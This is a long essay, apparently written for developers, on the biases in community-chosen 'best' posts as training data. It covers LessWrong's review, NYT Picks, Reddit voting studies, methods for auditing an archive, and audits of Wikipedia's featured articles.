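LessWrong's yearly review relies partly on the passage of time for a second opinion on posts. Its announcement, *Are we full of bullshit?*, argues that most of the forum's subjects don't allow easy experiments that would expose a bad idea, so members need another way to check whether the posts that excited them still make sense once the excitement has worn off.

According to LessWrong, members spend two weeks nominating posts for the review, a month writing reviews and two more weeks voting. To nominate a post, a member casts a preliminary vote on how important an intellectual contribution it was. A post needs two positive votes to reach the discussion phase and at least one written review to reach the final vote. The organizers introduced the preliminary vote because the number of posts had grown from 1,500 in the first review to 4,250 for 2021.

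*Voting results for the 2024 review* allows the same calculation as for The Motte, but with three gates:

- Members nominated 671 of 4,826 posts, or 13.9%.
- Of those, 196 received a review and ended with a positive vote total, or 29.2%.
- Of those, 50 entered the archive, or 25.5%.

The product is 1.0%, almost the same as at The Motte, but a model would learn different things from the two archives. The Motte's readers nominate a post soon after reading it, so a sharp reply to that week's news can get in. LessWrong's members choose posts they still remember and use, which favours essays with a memorable concept over a patient correction that settled one argument and that nobody had reason to mention again.

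The voting rules let members show how strongly they feel. A vote of strength 1 costs one point, strength 4 costs 10 and strength 9 costs 45, which fits the formula

cost = n(n + 1) / 2

for a vote of strength n. Each member has 500 points, enough for eleven votes of strength 9 or fifty of strength 4. A strong opinion about one post thus uses up points that could have supported several others.

One commenter objected that only very active members would have read enough posts to spend 500 points, which gives them extra influence. Of the 363 people who voted on the posts from 2024, only 135 cast six or more votes. The organizers also weight each ballot by the member's "Strong Vote power", which on LessWrong rises with karma, so members whom others have upvoted have more influence. The archive therefore mostly reflects the views of committed members.

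An even smaller group decides which posts meet the review requirement, since only 94 people wrote reviews. Another commenter pointed out that the requirement can also discourage criticism. Because even a hostile review qualifies a post for the final vote, someone who thinks an unreviewed post is bad has a reason to keep quiet until someone else reviews it. The commenter suggested letting reviewers mark a review as critical so that it wouldn't count towards qualification.

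In *Deeper reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 review*, the organizers extended the discussion phase and asked especially for critical reviews of the posts most likely to win. When the site features a winning post, it also displays any critical review of that post that has at least 10 karma. For example, a post about AI control that won the year before now has a prominent counterargument beside it.

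These reviews are probably the most valuable part of LessWrong's archive for a developer. In the announcement, LessWrong asks reviewers for specifics, such as "I've linked this to ~7 people and it helped them understand X" or an account of a particular misunderstanding the post caused, rather than just a verdict that the post is great or overrated. The reviews therefore supply the reasons that The Motte's curator has no time to write. A developer could use them to drop posts whose main claim turned out to be wrong, or to train a model to explain what is good and bad about an argument.

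Authorship is concentrated here too. Joe Carlsmith wrote six of the 50 winners (12%), including the first-place post. That may reflect merit, but a developer training on a single year's winners would get a noticeable amount of one writer's style.

### Letting staff choose directly

Moderators at The New York Times choose the NYT Picks, so a moderator has to notice a comment, but no enthusiastic reader has to nominate it. Readers' favourite topics therefore don't influence the selection, but the staff's attention and aims matter more.

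One of those aims is to show a range of views, so a comment's chances depend on how many others make the same point, not only on its quality. Suppose an article has eleven equally good comments, ten making the same objection and one making a different point. A moderator with two picks who wants variety will choose the unusual comment and one of the ten. The unusual comment is certain to be picked, while each of the others has a one in ten chance.

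Staff picks would exaggerate how common minority views are, the opposite of what happened in the election example, where the archive exaggerated the readers' favourite subject. This bias is arguably better for an assistant that has to describe several sides of a debate, as long as nobody uses the picks to teach the model how many people hold each view.

Picks can also change what people write later. Lambert and colleagues cite Wang and Diakopoulos, who found that a New York Times badge encouraged better and more frequent comments. If so, picks improve the pool of comments but also increase the share from people the staff already liked.

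### Helping moderators search

Moderators of a large forum can't read everything, and if they wait for nominations they miss whatever readers overlooked. Lambert and colleagues built the Positive Queue, a browser extension for Reddit, to help moderators search for good posts themselves. It works on the queue of posts that nobody has reported or removed, and colours each post and comment by how "desirable" a model predicts it to be, in five bands from the bottom fifth to the top fifth.

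Moderators can sort and filter the queue by seven measures. Two describe the post (predicted desirability and vote score), two describe its author (account age and karma), and three describe the comments below it (their average desirability, their average score and the number of newcomers). When moderators find something they like, they can press a "Curate" button, which adds a link to a "Best of the week" thread. Moderators of some communities, including r/AskHistorians, already compile such lists by hand.

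The tool predicts what readers would upvote instead of relying on them to nominate posts, so moderators can find good posts that very few people have read. But the desirability model was trained on votes, so it will tend to miss posts that voters undervalue. A chatbot trained on the resulting archive would pick up some of the voters' preferences, even though a moderator had approved every example.

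The predictions are also less reliable than their accuracy figures suggest. To train and test the model, Lambert and colleagues labelled the top quarter of contributions by score as desirable and the bottom half as undesirable, and discarded the quarter in between. If the quarters are equal in size, always answering "undesirable" would be right two thirds of the time, not far below the model's accuracy of about three quarters. In real use, the model would also have to rate the middling contributions, which are presumably the hardest.

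The filters could make authorship more or less concentrated. Each one sets a minimum, so a moderator can use the author filters to hide new accounts or those with low karma, but not to show only those accounts. The filter for newcomers in the comments, however, can lead moderators to threads where new members are taking part. Lambert and colleagues included these measures partly because earlier research found that positive feedback has an especially strong effect on newcomers.

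An "Explain" button lets moderators tell an author publicly why a contribution was good. They can choose from eleven reasons that moderators gave in an earlier survey, or write their own. This would be much more useful to a developer than an unexplained list, because thousands of examples would come with reasons, and giving each reason would take a moderator only a few clicks. But a busy moderator may pick the nearest listed reason instead of the real one.

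So far there is little evidence about how well this works. Lambert and colleagues contacted 28 moderation teams and found five moderators willing to test the tool on copies of posts in a private forum. The five liked the predictions and the new ways of reorganizing the queue. They were most sceptical of the features for communicating norms, such as the "Explain" button. The study didn't compare the posts moderators find with and without the tool, so it can't show whether the tool leads to a better archive.

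## What chosen posts share besides quality

Besides being good, chosen posts may be longer or easier to read than other posts, or written by better-known authors. Researchers have measured many of these traits on Reddit and in newspaper comments, but it is harder to tell which of them cause approval. If long posts do well, for example, it may be because readers like length or because popular authors write longer posts.

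### Wording that wins votes

In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2025) tried to separate the effect of a post's wording from the effects of its author and timing. They used 11 million posts written in 100 subreddits between May and September 2020. They counted a post as successful if its score was in the top quarter for its subreddit that month. They also looked at awards and "gold", two signs of approval that users bought for posts.

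Ideally, one would publish the same post twice, once with a question in it and once without. Since nobody can do that under identical conditions, the researchers looked for posts that had similar chances of success before anyone read them:

1. They drew three unsuccessful posts for every successful one, from the same subreddit and day. For votes, the unsuccessful posts came from the bottom half by score, which kept near misses out of the comparison.
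2. Within each subreddit, they trained a model to predict success without seeing the text. It used the age of the author's account and the author's record over an earlier two weeks, including how often they posted, how often moderators removed their posts and how well the posts scored.
3. They sorted the posts into ten groups by predicted chance of success. They kept a group only if it had at least ten posts of each kind and the authors' records were similar enough on both sides.
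4. Within these groups, they estimated how each trait of the text changed the odds of success, adjusting for the day and hour.

The results are odds ratios. An event with probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), so a post with a 25% chance of success has odds of 1 to 3, or 0.33. An odds ratio of 1.4 multiplies those odds by 1.4, giving 0.47, or a 32% chance. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in each trait on a post with a 25% chance of success.

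| Trait | Odds ratio for a high score | New chance, from 25% | Odds ratio for an award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad discussion prompt, not a narrow request for help | 1.43 | 32% | 1.15 |
| Easier to read | 1.40 | 32% | not significant |
| Larger share of questions | 0.71 | 19% | 0.81 |
| More conjunctions | 0.92 | 23% | 0.97 |
| More toxic | 0.95 | 24% | not significant |
| More hedging ("maybe", "perhaps") | 0.97 | 24% | 0.98 |

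Toxicity seems to matter surprisingly little, partly because the table shows its effect per standard deviation. Most posts have almost no toxicity, so an abusive post can be many standard deviations above the average and fare much worse than the table suggests.

Some of these results agree with what moderators want. In an earlier survey of 115 Reddit moderators, 46% wanted to encourage kind and civil behaviour, and toxic posts are less likely to be chosen. About 23% wanted to encourage participation and discussion, but asking questions and sounding tentative, which are common ways to draw other people into a discussion, both lower a post's odds of being chosen. Goyal and colleagues suggest that participation happens after a post appears, so it needn't show up in the post's wording. Members do reward posts that open up a broad subject, but they seem to prefer ones that don't consist mainly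 of questions.

A good assistant asks what the user meant when a request is ambiguous, and says "probably" when it isn't sure. A model trained on the votes in this study would learn to do less of both.

Adverbs such as "really" slightly raise the odds of a high score but slightly lower the odds of a paid award. Posts that mention money are a little more likely to receive awards and gold, and posts that express sadness are more likely to receive gold (odds ratio 1.06).

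These results depend on the researchers having measured everything that affects both a post's wording and its success. Pictures are an obvious exception. Someone who posts a striking photograph may write a short, simple caption and get votes because of the photograph. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their method only partly captures attached media and visibility from other subreddits. They also allowed the posters' records to differ by up to 0.3 standard deviations on average, while many statisticians recommend a limit of 0.1. The large effects of readability and questions are probably real, at least in direction, but a modest hidden difference could have produced a 3% change in the odds.

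The text of a post also doesn't explain most of its success or failure. A model that used all the measured traits of the text would rank a successful post above an unsuccessful one 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models trained on individual subreddits averaged 73%, and their advantage was largest in subreddits with unusual ways of talking. A model that used only politeness, supportiveness and agreement reached 57%.

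### What newspaper staff pick

Editors choosing online comments prefer longer ones, whereas newspaper editors have traditionally preferred short letters because print space is limited. *Making the Pick* compares 19,727 NYT Picks from 2019, which are comments chosen by New York Times editors, with comments that readers favoured (at least ten recommendations or three replies) and comments that everybody ignored. About 48% of the Picks had 90 words or more, compared with 31% of the readers' favourites and 20% of the ignored comments. Picks were also closer in content to the article and less likely to be toxic than comments in either of the other groups. Preferences varied by section, with longer Picks in the data-driven Upshot section than in New York regional news.

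The Picks were also more emotional. About 15% used very positive language, compared with 10% of readers' favourites, and 11% used very negative language, compared with 8%. But the sentiment tool adds up the emotional words in a comment before scaling the total, so a long comment can get a more extreme score than a short one with the same tone. Some of the difference may therefore come from the Picks being longer.

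There is also direct evidence that Picks are better comments. In *The Role of New York Times Picks in Comment Quality and Engagement*, Wang and Diakopoulos paid people to rate the quality of 100 Picks and 100 other comments from 1 to 5. The Picks averaged 3.80 and the others 3.10. The gap is about two thirds of a standard deviation, so many unpicked comments were rated higher than many Picks. The raters followed a description of quality that drew on the newspaper's own guidelines, so the result shows only that the staff apply the newspaper's standards fairly well.

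Wang and Diakopoulos then trained models to recognize Picks among 13 million comments. The best model would rank a Pick above an unpicked comment 83% of the time, but the models' inputs included how many recommendations and replies each comment had. Picks are more visible than other comments, so the badge may have brought in some of those recommendations. *Making the Pick* reports that Picks receive more recommendations on average, but its data don't include when the recommendations or the editors' decisions were made, so it can't show whether recommendations influence editors, Picks attract recommendations, or both.

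An author's reputation may also influence which posts are chosen. The editor in charge of the newspaper's comments told Digiday that moderators read so much that they get to know "hundreds, maybe a thousand commenters". A moderator who has enjoyed someone's comments for years will probably read the next one more generously.

### Good threads are harder to recognize than good posts

It is hard to judge a conversation from the approval one of its posts receives, so Napoles, Pappu and Tetreault (2017) judged whole threads in *Automatically Identifying Good Conversations Online (Yes, They Do Exist!)*. They counted a thread as good if it was engaging, respectful or informative. Annotators labelled about 2,300 Yahoo News threads and, for many of them, also coded whether each comment was persuasive, informative, off topic, or in agreement with another commenter.

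The best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.73 on 100 new threads, compared with 0.42 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of flagged threads that were good with the share of good threads that the classifier flagged, and a perfect score is 1. Removing the counts of thumbs up and thumbs down made little difference, so votes added little information beyond what was in the text and the users' histories.

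The classifier's scores also depended partly on a thread's topic. Words such as "hostage" and "deporting" counted against a thread, and "playlist" counted in its favour. People probably argue more politely about music than about immigration, but a classifier that relies on this will undervalue a careful exchange about deportation. On threads from debate forums, the classifier trained on Yahoo News scored 0.77, slightly below the 0.78 from always giving the most common answer. One trained on the debate forums scored 0.91 there. A quality classifier borrowed from another site will probably have learned that site's subjects and habits.

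### How one early vote spreads

Two equally good comments can end up with very different scores because the first person to read one of them happened to like it. People may be more likely to up-vote a comment when they see that it already has a high score, which researchers call *herding*. Ordinary vote data can't show how often this happens, because good comments also get up-votes on merit.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, solved this problem with a randomized experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote from them. The groups therefore had the same quality on average, and any lasting difference between them came from that first vote.

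A comment that started with an up-vote was 32% more likely to get another from its next viewer. Its final score was 25% higher on average, and it was 30% more likely to reach a very high score, according to MIT News. Down-votes attracted further down-votes, but also enough corrective up-votes for the comments to recover. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence, meaning that early ratings help determine the eventual score.

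The herding effect appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or the "fun" category. This is a concern for forums like The Motte, which mostly discusses politics and culture. Muchnik and colleagues attribute the herding to a mix of changed opinions, more people voting and the site's general tendency to upvote.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit with 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, with different results. A random up-vote raised the final score of posts by 11% on average but had no such effect on comments. A random down-vote lowered the final score of posts by 5% and of comments by 37%, with no sign of the correction seen in the earlier experiment.

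The most likely explanation is that Reddit's ranking depends on score, while the earlier site ordered comments by time. An early down-vote on Reddit can push a comment below its neighbours, where fewer people see it and can vote it back up. But the sites and their users also differed in other ways. Reddit scores are also extremely uneven, so a few hugely popular items strongly influence these averages.

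An early vote can affect a curator's choice in at least two ways. If the score is visible, it may sway the curator as it sways other readers. On a site that ranks by score, an early upvote also brings a post more readers, and so more chances of being nominated, even if the score is hidden from the curator. Neither experiment followed posts into an archive, so it is unclear how much of the effect remains when a curator reads the posts carefully.

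### Auditing an archive

Before training on an archive, a developer can adapt the method Goyal and colleagues used for votes to check how far traits like these explain which posts were chosen.

For each chosen post, the developer first draws an unchosen one from the same thread, so that both had roughly the same audience. If the developer instead compared the archive with posts that everyone ignored, almost any trait of popular posts would look like a trait of the curator's taste.

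The next step is to record four traits of each post:

- **Length**, in words.
- **Topic**. The Motte's weekly threads cover many subjects, so being in the same thread isn't enough.
- **Author**, described by how many posts and earlier selections they had at the time. With names instead, the classifier could memorize the winners.
- **Time**, both the date and how long after the start of the thread the post appeared.

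Anything that happened after the selection has to be left out, including recommendations that a badge may have attracted.

The developer then trains a simple classifier to guess from these traits alone which posts the curator chose, and tests it on threads that it hasn't seen. With equal numbers of chosen and unchosen posts, guessing would be right half the time. The share of the label that the traits explain is roughly

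share = (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5

An accuracy of 50% gives a share of 0%, and an accuracy of 100% gives a share of 100%. *Making the Pick* provides a real example with different traits. A classifier using only word categories, such as swearing and emoji, could tell Picks from readers' favourites 63.2% of the time, which is a share of about 26%.

This share estimates how much of the label a model could reproduce without learning anything about good argument. Length and fame can predict the label even if the curator doesn't care about them, since a well-supported argument takes space and good writers tend to become well known. A more complex classifier might also find patterns that the simple one misses.

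### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 1,000 chosen posts and 1,000 unchosen posts from the same threads, and for simplicity records only whether each is long or short. The developer also pays people to judge whether each post is charitable to opponents. The numbers here are invented:

| | Chosen posts | Charitable | Unchosen posts | Charitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 800 | 60% | 300 | 55% |
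| Short | 200 | 40% | 700 | 25% |

A classifier that labels every long post "chosen" and every short post "unchosen" is correct for 800 + 700 = 1,500 of the 2,000 posts. Its accuracy is 75%, so length alone explains about half of the label.

Overall, 56% of the chosen posts are charitable, compared with 34% of the unchosen ones. But long posts are more charitable in both groups, and the archive has far more of them, so the gap alone is not strong evidence that a model would learn charity from the archive.

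*Matching* removes this advantage by pairing each chosen post with an unchosen one of the same length. There are enough posts for 300 long pairs and 200 short pairs. In the matched sample, 52% of the chosen posts and 43% of the unchosen ones are charitable, so the gap shrinks from 22 points to 9. Chosen posts are still more often charitable, but more than half of the original gap came from length. The developer can check the matching by rerunning the length classifier on the matched posts, where it should do no better than guessing.

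The drawback is that matching throws away half of the chosen posts. *Inverse-probability weighting* keeps them all but counts some more heavily than others. If p is the probability that a post with given traits is a chosen one, the weights are

chosen post: 1 / p

unchosen post: 1 / (1 − p)

In this sample, 800 of the 1,100 long posts are chosen, so p is 0.73 and each chosen long post gets a weight of 1.375. Of the 900 short posts, 200 are chosen, so each of those gets a weight of 4.5. After weighting, the chosen posts count as 1,100 long posts and 900 short ones, and the same calculation gives the unchosen posts the same mix. The gap in charity is then 9.5 points, close to the result from matching.

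Weighting also makes the results less reliable, because a few posts count heavily. The 1,000 chosen posts give about as much precision as 720 equally weighted ones, which is still better than the 500 left after matching.

### More traits

Exact matches quickly become scarce as the developer adds traits. Five bands of length, ten topics and four periods of the day already make 200 combinations, before considering who wrote the posts. One solution is to match posts by their predicted probability of selection instead. Wang and Diakopoulos did this when they studied how Picks affect later commenting, pairing Picks with unpicked comments that had the same score from their model. Their model was meant to measure quality, which suited their question but wouldn't suit an audit, because matching on a prediction that uses signs of quality removes the difference the developer is trying to find.

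The best way to control for the author is usually to compare one person's chosen and unchosen posts from around the same time. This holds reputation and most habits of style constant, but it won't work for authors who post rarely.

Whether to remove a trait also depends on whether the developer wants the model to learn it. Removing the influence of length makes sense, since an assistant shouldn't copy it, but a developer would probably want to keep any preference the curator has for clear writing.

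### When the sample can't be corrected

Neither method can balance a trait nobody recorded. A curator might favour people they know from another site, and in the audit this would look like a preference for how those people write.

A more basic problem arises when readers never nominate a certain type of post. Suppose 150 of the 700 short unchosen posts are clarifying questions, and none of the chosen posts are. These questions then have no chosen post to match. Weighting fails too, because the weight is 1 divided by the probability of being chosen, which is undefined when that probability is zero. If the developer records only length, the audit won't reveal the problem, because it will pair clarifying questions with short arguments and the sample will appear balanced.

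Rare types of post cause a milder form of the same problem. If only one of the sample's 500 clarifying questions is a chosen post, that post gets a weight of 500, and the model will learn to ask questions almost entirely from one person's example. Developers can cap the weights, which leaves some imbalance, or drop any group with fewer than ten posts on either side, as Goyal and colleagues did.

If the developer drops the group, they still won't know what a good clarifying question looks like. To find out, they would have to ask the curator to judge a random sample of the questions that nobody nominated, or find examples outside the archive.

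## What Wikipedia's featured articles show about the label

An audit can show which traits predict that a post will be chosen, but not whether the chosen posts are good. That requires checking them against a standard. Wikipedia's editors have done this for years with their featured articles, and one outsider asked academic experts to do it too. The results are a reason to be cautious about trusting any community's "best" label.

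### How an article gains and loses the status

According to The Signpost's *History of the featured article process* (2008), Wikipedia's first list of good articles was a page called "Brilliant Prose", where editors informally listed articles they admired. In June 2003, one editor proposed a system more like the German Wikipedia's. Anyone could nominate an article, although self-nominations needed a second supporter, and an article passed if nobody objected within a week.

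The current process is much more demanding. An editor nominates an article, and other editors review it in public against written criteria for prose, comprehensiveness, factual accuracy, neutrality and other qualities. Coordinators then decide whether the reviewers agree that it should pass.

An article can also lose its featured status. According to Wikipedia's featured article review page, articles must meet today's standards, regardless of when they passed. An editor who thinks an article falls short first raises the problems on its talk page. If nobody fixes them, the article goes to a formal review, where editors discuss improvements without voting. If that fails, they argue for keeping or delisting it, and then the coordinators judge whether there is a consensus. The last two stages typically take two or three weeks, but editors who are still working on the article can always get an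 extension.

Featured articles are the best-documented case of community curation. Reviewers' comments stay public, including those on failed nominations, as does nearly every earlier version of each article. Researchers have therefore been able to study the reasons people give for awarding the label and for removing it, whereas The Motte publishes almost no such reasons. One early study of Wikipedia analysed 120 votes on whether to remove the label, cast between July 2004 and May 2005, according to AcaWiki's *Information quality work organization in Wikipedia*.

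Featured articles are a poor guide to conversation. Any editor can work on an article, its claims are supposed to rest on published sources, and people can keep correcting it indefinitely. A forum post usually has one author, who may be relying on memory or personal experience, and it rarely changes after the discussion ends. Articles also aren't written as replies, so a model could learn from them how to summarize a subject neutrally, but not how to respond to someone who has just disagreed with it.

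The evidence about the label does carry over to forums. Wikipedia's reviewers use written criteria and expect a source for each claim, while The Motte's curator doesn't try to certify accuracy. If Wikipedia's label is often wrong about accuracy, a forum's label is unlikely to be more reliable.

### An expert audit of 22 articles

In 2010 David Lindsey, a student at Georgetown University, asked subject experts to assess 22 featured articles and published the results in the journal *First Monday*. Bayer and Ross reported in *Study of featured article quality, Facebook integrates Wikipedia pages, and more* that nearly a third of the articles failed Wikipedia's criteria. Seven failed clearly, three were borderline, and 12 passed comfortably.

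The reviewers found several kinds of failure. The expert on Belarus gave five examples of factual errors and had no time to list the many others. The article on the composer Toru Takemitsu used only English-language sources, although the Japanese ones are much better. An article about the painting *The Swimming Hole* presented speculation about the painter's sexuality as fact. The reviewer of the California Gold Rush article thought it read like a high school student's work and found several omissions.

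Only one expert assessed each article, and one Wikipedia editor objected that the scores might reflect the experts' own tastes. Some academics are harsh about everything, and others may go easy on an article because they are pleased to see their subject covered. There is some support for this worry in the scores, since all three borderline articles got 8 out of 10 but the article on relativity passed with a lower score. A second set of experts might well have put a few articles in different groups.

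The sample is also small. Seven of the 22 articles failed (32%), but if the 22 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all featured articles that would fail is about 16% to 53%. The audit is therefore good evidence that failures were common in 2010, but it gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

### Had the articles decayed?

A Wikipedia editor called Shimgray compared the scores with the time since each article's promotion. Among the seven clear failures, articles promoted earlier had lower scores, though the other 15 showed little or no such pattern. Shimgray suggested that the review process might be sound and that articles had got worse afterwards because nobody was maintaining them.

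Lindsey replied that it was "absolutely impossible" to draw solid conclusions about this from so few articles, but thought that the data, if anything, suggested rising standards rather than decay. In the cases Lindsey had checked, the problems the experts described were already in the version that passed.

This check is better evidence than the correlation because it is based on the versions of the articles that passed, so later editors can't have introduced the errors found in them. But Lindsey hadn't checked every article. Rising standards can't explain everything either, because factual accuracy mattered in the early years too, and an article full of mistakes should not have passed even then.

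The editors who commented on Bayer and Ross's report mostly attributed the failures to rising standards. One noted that Wikipedia had promoted its Max Weber article, another of the clear failures, in 2006, when the criteria had required articles to be "well-researched" for only about a year. The same editor added that every sampled article promoted in 2009 or later had scored at least 7. That is encouraging, but the sample can't have included many such articles.

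### Readers judge the label as well as the article

Non-experts' opinions of an article matter too, especially if the aim is to train an assistant for the general public. The Signpost's *Effective collaboration leads to earlier article promotion* (2011) describes a study in which 64 students each read five articles from the Hebrew Wikipedia and chose the best and the worst. The five were a featured article, three articles with notices that they needed expansion, cleanup or rewriting, and an ordinary article without a notice.

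Fewer than half of the students chose the featured article as the best of the five. Random picking would select it 20% of the time, so the label may still have been informative, but three students thought the featured article was the worst. One complained that it had no pictures to explain an abstract concept, and the other two found it too advanced and detailed. These are reasonable complaints from a student, even if an expert would disagree.

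The researchers showed the featured label and the maintenance notices to only half of the students. Those students chose the featured article considerably more often, although they didn't acknowledge that the notices had influenced them. So when a developer pays people to check whether an archive's posts are better than other posts, the raters shouldn't know which ones the community chose, because otherwise their ratings will partly reflect respect for the label.

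### Re-reviewing 4,526 old articles

In 2020, Wikipedia's editors began a much larger check. They listed 4,526 featured articles last reviewed between 2004 and 2015. An article comes off the list when three reviewers mark it as satisfactory or when a formal review ends in keeping or removing its featured status.

The Signpost gives the totals up to the end of 2025. The table compares them with the totals from three years before.

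| End of year | Delisted | Kept or satisfactory | Delisted, as a share of all 4,526 | Delisted, as a share of resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 357 | 222 | 8% | 62% |
| 2025 | 556 | 322 | 12% | 63% |

Neither 12% nor 63% is the right failure rate. The rate would be 12% only if every unresolved article passed, and 63% only if the unresolved articles failed as often as the resolved ones.

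The true rate depends on u, the share of the unresolved articles that would lose the status if somebody finished reviewing them. About 19% of the articles are resolved and 81% are not, so

failure rate = 0.12 + 0.81 × u

If none of the remaining articles would fail, the overall failure rate is 12%. If 30% of them would fail, it is 36%. If 63% would, it is 63%, and if all of them would, it is 93%. The counts alone therefore only narrow the failure rate to between 12% and 93%.

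Several facts suggest that u is below 63%. Editors naturally nominate articles that look bad, and each can start only one formal review a week, so at least one regular reviewer saves nominations for the articles that most need them. Hundreds of the unresolved articles also already have one or two "satisfactory" marks and are waiting for another reviewer.

The resolved articles are also older than the rest of the list, because the project has concentrated on the oldest ones. About 80% of the articles resolved by the end of 2022 were last reviewed in 2004–2009, according to Wikipedia's *Unreviewed featured articles/2020/4Q2022*. Roughly two thirds of these lost featured status, compared with roughly a third of the resolved articles last reviewed in 2010–2015. If the resolved articles were typical of their period, the overall failure rate would be between a third and two thirds, whatever the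 mix of periods on the list.

Other considerations point the opposite way. The project encourages authors to check the articles they have kept up to date, so some of the best articles may have left the list early. Reviewers also show no sign yet of running out of bad articles. Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, they resolved another 299 articles, and 199 of those (67%) lost featured status.

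Some articles marked "kept" were also faulty when reviewers found them. In about a year, editors other than the original nominators repaired 38 articles well enough for them to stay featured. A developer who had downloaded those articles before the repairs would have got the faulty versions, still labeled as featured.

My best guess is a failure rate of about 40% for articles of this age, but a random sample of a few hundred articles would give a much better answer than the current list ever will. At about 100 articles a year, the editors would need more than 36 years to finish the list.

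### Decay, new criteria and original error

An article may be delisted because it got worse, because the criteria became stricter, or because the reviewers originally made a mistake. Editors interviewed by The Signpost about the re-review gave examples of the first two.

Articles get worse whether or not people edit them. Jimfbleak, who writes about birds, said that later additions often lack a reliable source, and that an untouched article can go out of date when biologists reclassify a species or its conservation status changes. Many of the early authors have left Wikipedia, so nobody is watching their articles.

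The best-known change to the criteria is the requirement for inline citations, which are footnotes attached to particular claims instead of a list of sources at the end. Editors then spent 2006 to 2010 bringing older articles up to standard. After that, participation in reviews fell sharply, and a decade's worth of unchecked articles built up. *Encyclopedic Anxiety* quotes a Wikipedian's "law" that editors' standards rise faster than the quality of articles does.

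The re-review totals don't separate these causes, but a developer could do so for a sample of delisted articles, because Wikipedia keeps old versions of the articles and the criteria.

| Finding | Cause | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The promoted version broke the criteria of its time | Original error | Leave the article out |
| The promoted version met the old criteria but not today's | New criteria | Decide whether the new criterion matters for the model |
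| The promoted version meets today's criteria, but later edits made it worse | Decay through editing | Use the promoted version |
| The text was right when it passed, but the subject has changed | Decay through neglect | Update it, or use it only as an example of style |

An article can belong in more than one row. For example, an article without inline citations may also contain mistakes that nobody noticed, partly because it was so hard to check.

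Some delisted articles are still useful, depending on what a developer wants the model to learn. A well-written article from 2005 with no footnotes may still be a good example of clear explanation, but it is a bad example for teaching the model to support its claims.

Unlike Wikipedia articles, forum posts can't have bad paragraphs added by strangers. But they can go out of date, and the curator may have made a mistake or had different standards at the time. Most forums have no procedure for removing a post from the archive, so these posts keep the label.

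Even a current featured article needs checking claim by claim. According to Wikipedia's featured articles FAQ, readers can trust most of a featured article, but not an arbitrarily chosen claim in it. In February 2026, an editor commenting on The Signpost's totals counted 137 featured articles with statements tagged as unsourced.

### Old articles as models for new ones

Wikipedia's editors use featured articles as examples of how to write, much as a developer would. The editor Hog Farm told The Signpost that it is often helpful to show an author a featured article on a similar topic, but that this is harder when many featured articles don't meet the current criteria.

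Another editor, Z1720, ran into this problem while helping people who had asked for changes to articles about companies. They wanted to see how such an article should look, so Z1720 searched for featured ones and found about eight, most of them far below the standard.

Z1720 could read all eight and notice that they were bad, which a model in training can't do. The example also shows why an average failure rate isn't enough, since nearly all the examples of a particular kind of article could be poor even if most featured articles were excellent.

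How well a subject's articles are maintained seems to depend on who is interested in it. According to Wikipedia's unreviewed featured articles page, biology, physics and astronomy, warfare and video games had the highest ratios of kept to delisted articles by the end of 2022. The page credits the editors who looked after them. A developer could therefore reasonably trust an old article on a battleship more than one on a bank. Using only articles that have passed a review in the last few years would be safer still, if enough of them remain.

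### Easy topics

Editors choose what to write about, and their choices don't match what people want to read. TCO, a Wikipedia editor, documented this in *Improving Wikipedia's important articles* (2011). Only 8% of the articles on Wikipedia's list of the 1,000 most vital topics were featured, and these made up about 2.5% of all featured articles. The typical vital article got about twenty times as many views as the typical featured article.

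Some important articles were very short. "Information technology", for example, had about 150,000 views a month but was only 14 sentences long. Articles about mushrooms, trains, American roads and hurricanes together made up about a tenth of Wikipedia's high-quality articles.

Two other analyses had similar results. According to The Signpost's *Vital articles debate*, the Harvard researcher Andreea Gorbatai found that only 3% of page views went to high-quality articles, a category that includes "good articles", a grade below featured. GroupLens' *Wasted Effort and Missed Opportunities* estimated that over 40% of views go to articles that would be much better if editors worked on what people read.

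The reason is probably that every featured article earns its author the same star. In 2011 the article on Queen Victoria, with 280,000 views a month, earned one, and so did the article on Frank Bladin, an Australian air force officer, with about 210. A narrow topic has fewer sources to read and fewer aspects to cover, so it is a faster way to earn a star. TCO guessed that a featured article on the snapping turtle might take three times as long to write as one on the Alabama red-bellied turtle, though it would have thirty times the readers.

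TCO also found that 22 people, 14% of the authors, wrote about half of the featured articles promoted in the first nine months of 2011. Their articles received only a fifth of the views. Authorship is concentrated at The Motte as well, but on Wikipedia many of the most productive authors specialize in particular subjects. A developer who limits the number of articles per author will therefore also get a better mix of topics.

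Articles whose editors had worked together before also went from "good" to featured at more than twice the usual rate, according to a study by MIT researchers that The Signpost summarized. Experienced teams may write better articles, but they may also know what reviewers want or have friends among the reviewers.

### The WikiCup

The WikiCup is an annual contest in which editors earn points for articles that pass review. Its critics thought it encouraged people to produce as many obscure articles as possible. TCO expected to confirm this, but found that editors preferred easy topics even without the contest. The WikiCup accounted for only a small share of new featured and good articles, and these were about as popular as the others.

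The contest did show how hard that preference is to change. In 2011, the organizers offered double points for articles on vital topics or topics covered by at least 20 other language editions. Of 308 articles, only four earned the bonus, and none were featured. TCO's turtle example suggests that this is because an important topic that takes three times as long and earns twice the points still gives the author only two thirds as many points per hour.

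Contestants also preferred the easier grade. A featured article was worth three times as much as a good article, but they produced 275 good articles and only 33 featured ones. The pattern was even stronger in 2025. *BeanieFan11, WikiCup victor of 2025, covers the results* (BeanieFan11, 2025) reports 689 good articles and almost 50 featured ones. BeanieFan11 won with 100 good articles, mainly about sports. The runner-up wrote 12 featured articles, mostly on ancient and medieval wars and treaties.

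The rules affect how people compete. Until 2025 the contest eliminated people after each round, and BeanieFan11's strategy was to barely survive the early rounds and then publish a lot in the last one. When the organizers began awarding points for every round, BeanieFan11 switched to competing hard throughout. But the new rules affected the timing of the articles more than their topics.

### Less scrutiny for obscure articles

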